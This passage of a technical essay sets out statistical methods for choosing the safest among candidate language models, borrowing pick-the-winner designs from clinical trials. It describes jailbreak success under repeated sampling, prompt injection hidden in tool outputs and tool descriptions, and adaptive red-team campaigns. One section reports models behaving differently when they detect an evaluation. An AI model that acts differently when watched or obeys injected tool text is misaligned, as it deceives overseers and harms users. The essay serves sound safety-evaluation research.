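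Repeated attempts can also raise the measured risk as much as an elaborate attack does. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 31% for the same model with one response per prompt. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study reached 88%.

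Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per query. By 10,000 samples, the share of queries that had produced a harmful response was about 10 percentage points higher for Llama than for Qwen.

Few developers can afford thousands of responses per prompt. With n responses to a prompt, of which c are unsafe, the developer can estimate the any-of-k rate for any k up to n as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), the chance that k responses drawn from the n include an unsafe one. Going beyond n requires a model. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a Beta distribution to the prompts' failure rates and extrapolate from n attempts to a larger number N:

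any-of-N rate ≈ 1 − (1 − any-of-n rate) × (n/N)^α.

Here α is the first parameter of the fitted Beta distribution. When α is small, many prompts have failure rates close to zero, so the any-of-N rate approaches 100% slowly.

They tested the method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges, and ran 10,000 real attempts per request as a reference. With only 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the any-of-1,000 rate with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed failure rate into the any-of-k formula, was off by 12.04 points on average because it assumes that a request with no failures in 100 attempts will never produce one.

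Feng and colleagues don't discuss whether the two models change places, but their results allow the comparison. The next table shows the attack that comes closest to reversing the models' order under both judges. The one-attempt rates are the means of the fitted Beta distributions.

| Judge | Model | One attempt | 1,000 attempts, measured | 1,000 attempts, predicted from 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
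| HarmBench classifier | Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| HarmBench classifier | GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 13% | 88.6% | 82.5% |

With the HarmBench classifier as judge, Llama is much safer than GPT-4.1-mini at one attempt but slightly less safe at 1,000. The fitted curves cross at about 50 attempts. With the other judge, the models are practically tied at 1,000 attempts, but the prediction puts GPT-4.1-mini 6 points ahead. An average error of 1.66 points is small enough to show that both models are easy to break with 1,000 attempts, but not to guarantee the right choice between two close candidates.

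For the other two attacks, both judges rank the models in the same order at one attempt and at 1,000. The order reverses in only one of the six comparisons, where both models fail on more than 90% of requests by 1,000 attempts. A developer can expect reversals mainly when the models' failure rates at one attempt are close or when one model's failures are much more concentrated than the other's.

The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in 9 of the 12 combinations, but it implies that every prompt will eventually succeed, which would be badly wrong for Model B. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some prompts never succeed, so the any-of-N rate levels off below 100%. However, 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a prompt that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

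### The same attack in a different place

The order can also depend on where an attack enters. AI agents use tools, such as a program that retrieves bank transactions, and an attacker can hide instructions in the text that an agent receives from these tools. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put malicious text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which the agent reads before choosing a tool. They tested 13 models on four groups of tasks, changing only where the text appeared.

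Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%, 95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%) changed order between the two places. About half would change order if the two rankings were unrelated, so a model's rank in one place barely predicted its rank in the other. Across the four groups of tasks, the share of pairs that changed order ranged from 38.5% to 57.7%.

This count gives a swap between two nearly equal models as much weight as a swap between very different ones, and a selection rule with a margin would ignore many of the small swaps. But some of the differences were large. The attack succeeded against Gemini-3-Flash 8.8% of the time from the tool's output and 74.6% of the time from the tool's description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. With 100 independent trials per model, a selection test would almost certainly pick Gemini-3-Flash as the safer of the two against attacks from the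 output, and GPT-4.1 against attacks from the description.

A developer who knows how attacks will arrive can combine the two rates. If a share w of attacks comes through tool descriptions, Gemini-3-Flash fails on 8.8 + 65.8w percent of attacks and GPT-4.1 on 54.9 − 48.1w percent. Gemini-3-Flash is safer if w is below about 0.40, and GPT-4.1 is safer above that. But attackers will tend to use whichever place works better, so each model's higher rate may be the more realistic target. GPT-4.1 is safer on that target, at 54.9% against 74.6%. To use it in the posterior rule, the developer draws a failure rate for each place, keeps the higher one for each candidate, and compares the candidates on those rates.

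Ranking models by the higher of their two rates changed the order less often, swapping 15 of the 78 pairs compared with the ranking from tool outputs alone. Most models had little weakness that the tool-output test missed. The higher rate exceeded the tool-output rate by a median of only 1.4 points, and two models accounted for much of the 9.1-point average difference. But attacks through tool outputs succeeded less than 10% of the time against only two models, and attacks through tool descriptions succeeded more than 10% of the time against both. Sakib and colleagues tested only two places and one main family of malicious text, so the share of swaps could be quite different with other places or other text.

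The results of Feng and colleagues suggest that a test can also favour one candidate because of where its attacks were developed. According to the fitted curves and the HarmBench classifier, Llama-3.1-8B is safer than GPT-4.1-mini at one attempt under two of the attacks, but under the third it fails 68% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4.1-mini. The third attack comes from a system trained against Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the model under test, from transfer attacks, developed on a different model. The third attack is a transfer attack on both candidates, but its origin probably makes it more effective against Llama. A fair selection trial needs the same amount of attack development against every candidate. Otherwise, a developer whose red team has spent months on the current model and a day on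 its possible replacement will tend to find the replacement safer.

Tests without an attacker can also rank models differently. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) measured whether four frontier models looked for signs of danger before acting and whether they stopped when they found any. The models that checked most often were not necessarily those that stopped most often. A test that includes the warning in the prompt measures only whether a model stops, so it could rank a model that rarely checks above one that usually does.

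### Behaviour under test and in use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. It is a problem for model selection if the candidates behave differently as a result. Call a candidate's failure rate in use minus its failure rate in the test its shift. Then, for two candidates X and Y,

gap in use = gap in test + (Y's shift − X's shift).

Suppose X fails 5% of trials in the test and 12% in use, while Y fails 8% in the test and 9% in use. With 1,000 test trials each, a typical result is 50 failures for X and 80 for Y, which gives a probability of about 0.997 that X is safer by any amount. But in use, Y is safer by 3 percentage points. More trials would only make the wrong answer look more certain, as they do when a judge treats the candidates differently.

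If both rates had risen by 7 points, to 12% and 15%, the terms in brackets would have cancelled and X would have been the right choice. But a shared shift isn't always harmless. If both rates doubled, to 10% and 16%, X would still be safer, but its lead would grow from 3 points to 6, which exceeds a 5-point margin.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, measured such shifts directly. They worded each of 20 requests in two ways and introduced each wording as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, and as a standalone request. Each model answered every version seven times, for 840 responses per model. The judge saw the request and the response but not the introduction. The table shows how much more often each model complied harmfully when the introduction mentioned an evaluation than when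 it mentioned a live user.

| Model | Difference in harmful compliance, evaluation minus live use |
| --- | --- |
| OLMo-3 7B | −3.6 points |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.0 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +9.3 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +12.1 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B | +17.5 points |

Only OLMo-3 behaved better when the introduction told it about an evaluation. Three of the others behaved worse, so a test with that introduction would make them look less safe than they are with live users. When OLMo-3 is compared with Llama-3.1 8B, the two models' errors together favour OLMo-3 by 21.1 points. If OLMo-3 led by less than that in the test, Llama would be safer with the live-user introduction.

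These results come from a pilot study with few requests, and a single request produced 29 of OLMo-3's 48 harmful responses. When a different safety classifier judged the same responses, OLMo-3 still did better under the evaluation introduction, but only Llama-3.1 8B differed significantly from OLMo-3. The phrase "internal safety evaluation" also mentions safety, which may change a model's responses whether or not it is being tested. Burnat and Davidson therefore make no claim about deception or intent.

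Newer models can often recognize a test without being told that it is one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed models, the newest did best. So when a developer compares a new model with an old one, the two will often differ in their ability to recognize tests.

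Even checkpoints of the same model can differ in how often they say they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which this rose from 20% to 80% of cases during training. But Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, which doesn't show that they behave differently when they do.

Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes how safely a model behaves. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested also refused more often and got inflated safety scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing a model's awareness altered its safety behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites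 an experiment in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

*SayDo* (2026) tested frontier models in November as they answered questions about hazardous tasks or controlled simulated robots. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes with continuous robot control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and occurred in a fifth of test episodes but never in use,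 the test would understate the model's failure rate in use by 3 percentage points. An error of that size could reverse the ranking of two models only if their failure rates were close.

Suspicion may not be the cause, however, because some tasks may both look more like a test and be easier to refuse. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that the situation was probably a simulated test in which refusing might be correct, then carried out the unsafe instruction anyway. Reading the reasoning can't settle the matter for every candidate. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries contained no signs of suspicion, and the GPT models returned too little reasoning to judge. Excluding every episode with visible suspicion would correct only DeepSeek's score.

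It is better to compare behaviour by giving every candidate the same requests in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and checking whether the gap between candidates changes. If the developer splits a fixed number of independent trials evenly between the two forms, the estimated change in the gap has four times the variance of the estimated gap itself, so measuring the change equally precisely takes four times as many trials. Using the same requests in both forms reduces the number needed if the outcomes are correlated.

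If the budget is too small for that, the developer should run the whole trial in the more realistic form. Li and colleagues' benchmark also measures how easily models recognise particular tests, which can help a developer choose one that models are less likely to recognise. Burnat and Davidson recommend varying the introductions and replacing them periodically, because a developer could train a model to behave consistently with the published wording but not with other cues.

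### Attackers who learn

The any-of-k formula assumes that every attempt on a prompt has the same chance of success. That is reasonable when someone repeats the same request, but the chance changes between attempts when an attacker reads each answer and adjusts the next prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that near-duplicate prompts, independent variations and adaptive attacks each produce a different curve of cumulative success.

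Suppose an attacker fails 99 times against X, succeeds on the 100th attempt, and can then repeat the success at will. After 100 attempts, the share of unsafe outputs is 1%. After 200, it is 50.5%. Neither figure estimates a fixed property of X, because the share depends on when the attacker stops. A binomial model would also treat the last 100 outputs as independent evidence, although they all follow from one discovery.

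If Y fails 5% of the time and the attacker never learns anything useful about it, which model is safer depends on how many attempts the attacker makes and whether we measure the chance of any unsafe output or the number of them. With 50 attempts, the attacker gets no unsafe outputs from X but has a 92% chance of getting at least one from Y. With 200 attempts, the attacker almost certainly gets at least one from each model, and gets about ten times as many from X.

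The solution is to treat the whole campaign as one trial, as Kaur's argument about adaptive red-teaming implied. The developer sets a goal and a budget of attempts or hours, then records whether the attacker reached the goal within that budget. The outcomes of separate campaigns can then go into the posterior rule. If 2 of 10 campaigns succeed against X and 6 of 10 against Y, the probability that X is safer is 0.96, with flat priors and no margin.

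The sample-size formula applies to campaigns too. If the true success rates are 20% and 60%, the developer needs about 16 campaigns per candidate for a 90% chance of a decision at θ = 0.90, again with no margin. If the rates are 20% and 40%, the developer needs about 66, which few could afford with expert attackers. Developers will usually have to accept a higher chance of an undecided result or use automated attackers.

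The campaigns must also be independent. An attacker who works on X first may get better at attacking Y as a result. Clinical crossover trials, in which each patient takes both treatments in turn, have a similar problem when the first treatment's effects carry over into the second. The developer can randomly assign different attackers to each candidate, or have half the attackers start with X and half with Y. If one person runs several campaigns, the results will be correlated in the same way as repeated samples of a prompt.

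Attackers keep learning from each other after release. Once someone publishes a method that works, others can succeed on their first attempt, and the failure rate in use rises until the developer fixes the weakness. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) forecasts the number of incidents by multiplying a model's failure rate by the expected number of queries, but warns that this is only a first approximation that does not model adaptive or adversarial behaviour. Two candidates in a selection trial may therefore have equal campaign success rates but differ greatly in how easily others can reuse a successful attack. The developer can test this by having new attackers repeat each successful method on new goals.

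### What the result may claim

A selection trial can show that a candidate is probably the safest of those tested under a specified prompt distribution, attempt budget and scoring rule. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly propose that, before any red-teaming that produces a rate, evaluators specify what counts as success, the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack, and how to combine individual results into one figure. The conditions include the system prompt, the temperature, the tools, and what the attacker knows.

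Prompts labelled "harmful" need careful checking, because some may be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had written to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. With prompts like these, a trial would count some useful answers as failures and could favour the candidate that refuses the most.

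The scoring rule can change how much safer one model appears without changing which model ranks as safer. Broadwater compared Gemma 3N with GPT-OSS 20B on 90 prompts, with 100 responses to each. Gemma failed 4.25 times as often when only harmful responses counted as failures. The ratio was 11.4 when other failures to refuse also counted, and 2.5 when incoherent text counted as well. GPT-OSS was safer under all three rules, but a developer requiring a ratio of at least 3 would select it under only the first two.

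A complete claim might read: "Of the three candidates, A has the lowest probability of giving at least one unsafe answer in ten attempts at a request from this set, with the production system prompt and temperature, as scored by this judge." A developer who wants to cover several attempt budgets or kinds of attack can require a candidate to win on all of them. A posterior draw then counts as a win for X only if X beats Y by more than the margin on every target. If the two targets were tool outputs and tool descriptions, the developer could select neither Gemini-3-Flash nor GPT-4.1 under this rule, and would have to decide which kind of attack matters more.

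## Can the trial stop early, or reject every candidate?

Under the rule of Komaki and colleagues, the developer either selects the leading candidate or chooses between the two on other factors. The rule has no option to reject both. If X fails 20 of 100 trials and Y fails 40, P(better) is about 0.99 with a 5-point margin, so the rule selects X, although a model that fails a fifth of its tests may be unfit for release. The rule also has only one analysis, at the end, so the developer must run every planned trial even when one candidate does badly from the start.

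### A floor under the winner

Some cancer researchers set a minimum response rate for the winner. In *A randomised phase II trial of docetaxel vs docetaxel and irinotecan*, a lung cancer study with 53 patients per arm, the treatment with the higher response rate won only if its rate was at least 15%. But a minimum observed rate is weak protection. If both treatments had true response rates of exactly 15%, each would reach the minimum in about 55% of studies, and the one with the higher observed rate would reach it in about 80%.

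*A Two-Stage Design for Choosing among Several Experimental Treatments and a Control* (Thall, Simon and Ellenberg, 1989) uses a fixed floor on the success rate to decide whether the trial continues to a second stage. In the first stage, investigators randomise patients among the new treatments and find the one with the highest success rate. If that rate is below the floor, the trial ends. Otherwise, the second stage compares that treatment with a standard control. The design sets the floor and the two sample sizes to minimise the expected number of patients.

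Chen, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian pick-the-winner design in a randomized phase II clinical trial*, join a floor to a posterior comparison. Each arm first has to pass Simon's two-stage test, a standard way to screen a single drug. In their lung cancer trial, a response rate of 20% counted as ineffective and 40% as promising:

1. Treat 17 patients in each arm, and drop any arm with three or fewer responses.
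2. Treat 20 more patients in each remaining arm. An arm passes if more than 10 of its 37 patients respond.
3. If neither arm passes, declare no winner. If only one passes, it wins.
4. If both pass, select the new combination, arm B, if the posterior probability that it has the higher response rate is above 0.80.

When the true response rates are 40% for B and 20% for A, the design correctly selects B in 86% of simulated trials. In 82% of trials, B wins because A fails the two-stage test, so the posterior comparison adds only 4 percentage points. The comparison matters more when the weaker arm is good enough to pass. With true rates of 40% and 25%, the design correctly selects B in 75% of trials, and the comparison contributes 11 of those 75 percentage points.

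A conventional randomised trial with 37 patients per arm would have only 62% power at the same 9% error rate. But that 9% is only the chance of wrongly selecting B when both treatments have a true response rate of 20%. The chance of wrongly selecting either treatment is about 17%.

If both treatments have a true rate of 40%, each passes about 90% of the time, so in about 18% of trials exactly one passes and wins by luck. With 11 responses against 10, the design declares a winner even though the posterior probability that it is better is only about 0.60. This helps explain why *An Improved Bayesian Pick-the-Winner (IBPW) Design for Randomized Phase II Clinical Trials* (Lei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) criticises the 2017 design, saying it "cannot easily control" its overall error rates. The paper's revised design keeps the two stages but chooses the sample sizes and cut-offs together, so that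 both kinds of error stay within set limits under the investigators' hypotheses.

### The matching rule for models

For models, the developer can keep the selection score and add a second condition. If p₀ is the safety bar, the developer selects X only if

λ* > θ and Pr(p_X < p₀) > θ₀,

where θ₀ is the certainty that the developer requires about the bar, such as 0.95. The second probability is the area under X's posterior to the left of p₀. Any candidate that the developer chooses on other grounds must also meet the second condition, or a tie could let in an unsafe model. If no candidate meets it, the developer selects none.

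For the three candidates in the running example, the probabilities are as follows.

| Candidate | Failures in 100 trials | Probability of a failure rate under 10% | Probability of a failure rate under 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| B | 7 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| C | 15 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |

With a 10% bar, only A qualifies, which settles the earlier tie between A and B. The bar adds no evidence that A is safer than B, so the developer can release A but can claim only that A has met the bar and B has not yet.

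No candidate qualifies with a 5% bar, since a model can fail at most one of 100 trials and still qualify. If A's true failure rate is 4%, it would need about 2,700 trials for an 80% chance of qualifying, because 4% is so close to the bar.

To pass a 1% bar, a model that never fails needs about 300 trials. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% needs about 1,940 trials to have an 80% chance of passing, and it passes if it fails no more than 12 times. The tester can stop this longer test at the 13th failure without affecting the error rates, because the model can no longer pass. A model that fails 3% of the time would usually reach its 13th failure after about 430 trials.

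### A bar or a control model?

Wathen and Thall left fixed standards out of their simulations because using one means assuming that the existing treatment's response rate is known exactly and will be the same in the new trial, which they consider very unrealistic. A fixed safety standard for AI models has a similar weakness. A harder set of prompts or a stricter judge can make every candidate fail the standard even though none of the models has changed.

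The control suggested earlier, the model already in use, avoids this problem because the developer tests it with the same prompts and judge as the candidates. But a candidate that is safer than an unsafe control may still be unsafe. It is therefore better to use both. Jacob, Uvarova and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a multi-arm multi-stage Bayesian design for phase II drug selection*, do so for drugs, and their three rules carry over to models:

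- Drop a candidate if its failure rate is probably above the bar.
- Drop a candidate if it is unlikely to be safer than the control.
- Select a candidate if it is probably safer than the control by more than the margin.

In their example, "probably" means a posterior probability above 0.9 and "unlikely" means one below 0.1.

### Harmful compliance and over-refusal together

A model can meet any limit on harmful outputs by refusing every request. Some clinical designs deal with the equivalent problem by monitoring two outcomes at once. *DODII* (Yu, Wang and Lin, 2023) combines continuous monitoring with a pick-the-winner rule for choosing a dose, using both efficacy and toxicity. *Bayesian Optimal Designs for Multi-Arm Multi-Stage Phase II Randomized Clinical Trials* (Mulier, Chevret and colleagues, 2024) describes the method for several drugs in detail.

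In their design, every patient has one of four outcomes: response with toxicity, response without it, toxicity alone or neither. A Dirichlet posterior covers all four, and adding the relevant cells gives a Beta posterior for the response rate and another for the toxicity rate. At each look, investigators stop an arm if either the probability that it is ineffective or the probability that it is too toxic exceeds

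cut-off = 1 − a × (n/N)^g,

where n is the number of patients so far, N is the planned number, and simulations determine a and g. With a = 0.9 and g = 1, for example, the cut-offs at four equally spaced looks are 0.775, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.10. The first look therefore stops only an arm that is doing very badly, while at the last look an arm has to be probably acceptable on both outcomes.

For models, the two outcomes are harmful compliance and over-refusal, each with its own threshold. The calculation is simpler than for drugs because harmful compliance is measured on harmful prompts and over-refusal on harmless ones, so two separate Beta posteriors are enough.

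Mulier and colleagues set their cut-offs by simulating drugs that are both ineffective and too toxic, and they warn that false positives can exceed the intended rate when a drug fails on only one outcome. Suppose a model exactly at a bar has a 10% chance of passing that part of the test, independently of the other part. A model exactly at both bars then passes the whole test 1% of the time. But a heavily cautious model that almost never complies with harmful requests and is exactly at the bar for over-refusal passes 10% of the time. The developer should therefore set the cut-offs using models that fail on only one outcome, which Mulier and colleagues suggest as a stricter option for drugs.

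### What repeated looks do to error rates

Komaki and colleagues exclude interim analyses and mention sequential decisions only as a possible extension. They do so because ties must be settled on secondary factors, such as toxicity, which require following every patient to the end. This reason hardly applies to AI models, because a judge can score their outputs within minutes. The developer can check the score after every batch and may be tempted to stop as soon as it passes θ.

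Even when each of those scores correctly summarizes the data so far, the rule will still produce more false winners. The next table shows how often it names a winner between two equally safe candidates, with θ = 0.95, flat priors, no margin and equally spaced looks. The rates are calculated with the normal approximation.

| Number of looks | Studies with a false winner |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
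| 2 | 16% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 20 | 42% |

This doesn't contradict the posterior. If candidates differed as the prior describes, the leader would be safer in at least 95% of the studies that stopped at 0.95 or above, however often the developer checked the results. But a flat prior assigns zero probability to two candidates being exactly equal, and if they are equal, any declared winner is false. Two checkpoints of the same model can be nearly equal.

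Ryan, Brock and colleagues (2020), in *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses*, show the same effect in clinical trials. In their first example, a treatment succeeds if the posterior probability that it reduces the risk is above 0.9. They report that one extra look halfway through raises the false positive rate to 19%, and that a threshold of 0.95 lowers it to 9.8%. These figures match the results for two independent tests, 1 − 0.9² and 1 − 0.95². But the two looks are not independent, because the final data include the interim data, so the correct rates should be about 15% and 8%. The extra look still raises the false positive rate.

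The second example adds as many as 50 interim looks at the data to a lung injury trial planned for 1,334 patients. Looks that could stop the trial for success raised the false positive rate above its 2.5% target. Looks that could stop it only for futility (when success had become unlikely) generally lowered the false positive rate, but also lowered the power.

Ryan and colleagues say that a strict Bayesian could ignore these error rates, which is more accepted in exploratory trials than in confirmatory ones. *Statistical significance and its critics* objects that the high error probability "would still be there" but would not appear in the posterior. This objection is persuasive for a developer who releases the winner without a further study. Such a developer can fix the number of looks in advance and raise the threshold. With five equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 0.983 at each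 one brings the rate of false winners in the table back to 10%.

With a margin, repeated looks produce fewer false winners in the long run, because the scores of two equal candidates settle near the tie weight as trials accumulate. Most of the remaining false winners come from the earliest looks, so the first look shouldn't come too soon.

### Dropping a candidate halfway

Dropping a weak candidate is less risky than declaring a winner early, since the study continues with the others. Suppose that after 50 trials each, A has 2 failures, B has 4 and C has 8. The probability that C is safer than A is 0.026, so the probability that C is the safest of the three is even lower. If the developer drops C, the remaining 150 trials go to A and B, which finish with 125 each instead of 100. This reduces their standard errors by only about 10%.

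A trial can also drop a candidate because of misleading early results. Jacob and colleagues applied their rules to a trial that compared a standard drug for a bone marrow disorder with two combinations. After about 20 patients per arm, one combination looked worse than the standard drug and could have been dropped. But by 40 patients per arm, the probability that it was better than the standard drug was 0.32, well above their cut-off of 0.1. In the trial's final results, reported by Mulier and colleagues, 42.0% of patients responded to the standard drug, and 41.2% and 40.0% to the combinations. Dropping the combination would have done no harm, because neither combination did better than the standard drug, but there would have been little support for concluding that it was worse.

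In their five-arm trials with a control, Wathen and Thall dropped a treatment if the probability that it was better than the control by 20 points fell below 0.01. Although this threshold is very low, they checked it continuously after the first 50 patients, and the rule removed the one superior treatment in 7% to 8% of trials with 250 patients.

### Shifting trials towards the leaders

Adaptive randomisation assigns more patients to the treatments that are doing well, instead of dropping arms. Wathen and Thall compared four Bayesian versions with equal randomisation. The simplest assigns each patient to a treatment with a probability equal to the current posterior probability that the treatment is the best. The second uses the square roots of those probabilities, which makes the split more even. The third starts close to equal randomisation and adapts more as the trial goes on. The fourth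 uses the same probabilities as the first but keeps them between 10% and 90%. All four begin with 10 patients in each arm.

The table shows how often each method selected the best treatment when that treatment had a response rate of 40% and the other four had 20%. The researchers set each method's threshold to give the 5% rate of false winners described earlier.

| Assignment method | With a control arm, 250 patients | With a control arm, 500 patients | Without a control arm, 250 patients |
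| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 66% | 85% | 75% |
| Probability of being best | 44% | 53% | 78% |
| Square root | 46% | 67% | 81% |
| Gradual | 48% | 77% | 82% |
| Between 10% and 90% | 67% | 87% | 80% |

With a control arm, three of the four adaptive methods did much worse than equal randomisation. The simplest one was less successful with 500 patients than equal randomisation was with 250. On average, it assigned 152 patients to the best treatment but only 23 to the control, which was too few for a precise comparison. Equal randomisation assigned 70 to the best treatment and 72 to the control.

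Avoiding a very small control arm seems to matter, not just the arm's average size. The control arm averaged 35 patients under the bounded method and 34 under the square-root method. But in 95% of trials, it had between 23 and 60 patients under the bounded method and between 11 and 70 under the square-root method.

Without a control arm, all four adaptive methods did slightly better than equal randomisation. When the response rates were evenly spaced from 20% to 40%, they selected the best treatment in 21% to 26% of trials, compared with 19% for equal randomisation. A developer who includes the current model as a control should therefore fix that model's share of the tests, but can adapt the candidates' shares.

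Doctors also adapt trials so that more patients receive the better treatment. A red-team trial has no patients, so developers' only reason to adapt one is to reach a better decision with the same number of tests.

### Best-arm identification for language models

Best-arm identification deals with exactly that problem: how to spend a limited number of tests so as to name the best option with high probability. Tolochinsky and colleagues published such a method for language models, PULSE, in May 2026. It builds on an older method, UCB-E, which at each step tests the model with the highest value of

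average score so far + √(a/n),

where n is the number of questions the model has answered and a is a constant. The second term favours models that have had few tests. PULSE combines this with the bias-corrected predictions mentioned earlier, which it bases on how similar models did on similar questions.

In pools of 1,000 models, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. UCB-E is already adaptive, so this figure doesn't measure the saving over an equal split. Without its bias correction, PULSE treated predictions as real scores and did worse than UCB-E, which used no predictions.

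In August 2026, Zouhar and colleagues studied correlated arms, which arise when every model translates the same texts and a hard text lowers all their scores. They aimed to rank the models correctly, with most weight on the top places. In simulations on 37 past translation contests, giving each model a number of tests proportional to 1 divided by its current rank produced an average weighted rank correlation of 0.951 with the full results, compared with 0.924 for an equal split.

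That advantage disappeared when the texts were ordered from easiest to hardest. The leading systems then got harder texts than their rivals, and the rank-based method scored 0.849, below the 0.873 for an equal split. Adjusting the scores for each text's difficulty raised it to 0.903. A safety tester who allocates tests adaptively should therefore put the prompts in random order or adjust for their difficulty. The researchers also warn that human judges may change their standards as they see more output from good systems.

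Two other methods reduce the number of annotations instead of the number of model calls. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) has every model answer every query, then collects reference answers only where the likely winners disagree. *Which LLM to pick?* also selects which queries to annotate, but does so as they arrive, while the current leading model is already in use.

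| Method | Goal | Best reported result | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tolochinsky and colleagues | Find the best model on a fixed benchmark | 46% fewer model calls | Another adaptive method |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Rank the top translation systems | Correlation of 0.951 | 0.924 for an equal split |
| Durmazkeser and colleagues | Find the best model for a fixed pool of queries | 81.8% fewer annotations | The strongest of several adapted methods |
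| *Which LLM to pick?* | Find the best model for a stream of queries, and use it meanwhile | 71.67% fewer annotations | Competing methods |

These percentages can't be compared with one another, and none of them predicts the saving in a safety test. One reason is that best-arm methods devote much of their testing to telling nearly tied models apart, which a developer with a 5-point margin doesn't need to do. Tolochinsky and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by adding up 1/gap² over all the models, where the gap is the distance from the best one. A rival 1 point behind adds 100 times as much difficulty as a rival 10 points behind.

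The methods also always name a best model, even if all of them are unsafe. Choosing prompts on which the candidates disagree makes it even harder to check whether a model meets a safety bar, because the failure rate on those prompts isn't the failure rate on the whole set. PULSE's predictions rely on patterns in past scores, which would probably be much harder to find if nearly every score were a pass. With only a handful of candidates, the developer can get most of the benefit by dropping a clearly worse candidate at one planned interim check.

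### The winner's measured rate is too low

Suppose five models all have a true failure rate of 1% and the developer runs 1,000 trials of each. Each model should fail about 10 times, but some will be lucky, and the developer picks the luckiest. On average, the winner has 6.5 failures, so its measured rate is 0.65% (the normal approximation gives 0.63%). The error grows with the number of models:

| Equally safe models | Average measured rate of the winner (true rate 1%) |
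| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.82% |
| 5 | 0.65% |
| 20 | 0.46% |
| 100 | 0.31% |

Choosing any of these models does no harm, but reporting the winner's measured failure rate as its true rate is a mistake, because selection biases it downward. A separate flat prior for each model doesn't correct this bias. If the winner has 6 failures in 1,000 trials, its posterior gives a probability of 0.87 that its failure rate is under 1%, even though the true rate is exactly 1%. A hierarchical prior, which treats the candidates as members of one group, moves the winner's estimate back towards the group average. The size of that correction depends on the statistical model, and a developer with only two or three candidates has little data to check that model.

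This bias also makes the safety bar easier to pass. In the test that allows at most 12 failures in 1,940 trials, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% passes about 5% of the time. If five such models take the test and the developer keeps the one with the fewest failures, the winner passes about 23% of the time.

Gao, Ye and Zhao (2026), in *On marginal and conditional error in adaptive clinical trials*, distinguish two error rates. Most methods control the marginal error, which is an average over all the selections a trial might have made. Regulators decide on the one hypothesis the trial selected, so they also need to know the conditional error, which is how often that hypothesis is wrongly rejected given that it was selected. A developer who releases one model needs to know this too.

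Fresh trials solve the problem because their results don't depend on how the developer chose the model. The developer could run 1,000 trials of each of the five models, pick a winner, and then run 1,940 new trials of that model. If its true failure rate is 1%, it has a 5% chance of passing the second stage. The total is 6,940 trials, compared with 9,700 for testing all five models against the bar. If the winner fails, the developer can test the runner-up in the same way, but each further attempt adds another chance of passing an unsafe model.

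Early stopping adds to the bias because a study that stops when the lead is large tends to stop when the leader has been lucky. Adaptive allocation can have a similar effect. Wathen and Thall cite earlier simulations of two-arm trials in which adaptive methods often had much larger estimation bias than equal randomisation.

### Many checkpoints, one test set

A selection trial compares its candidates once, but a team training a model may test dozens of checkpoints on the same prompts over several months, keeping the best one each time. If training made no difference to safety and the results were independent, the table above would apply, and the best of 20 checkpoints would appear to have less than half its true failure rate. But checkpoints of one model probably fail on many of the same prompts, so their results vary less and this part of the bias is smaller.

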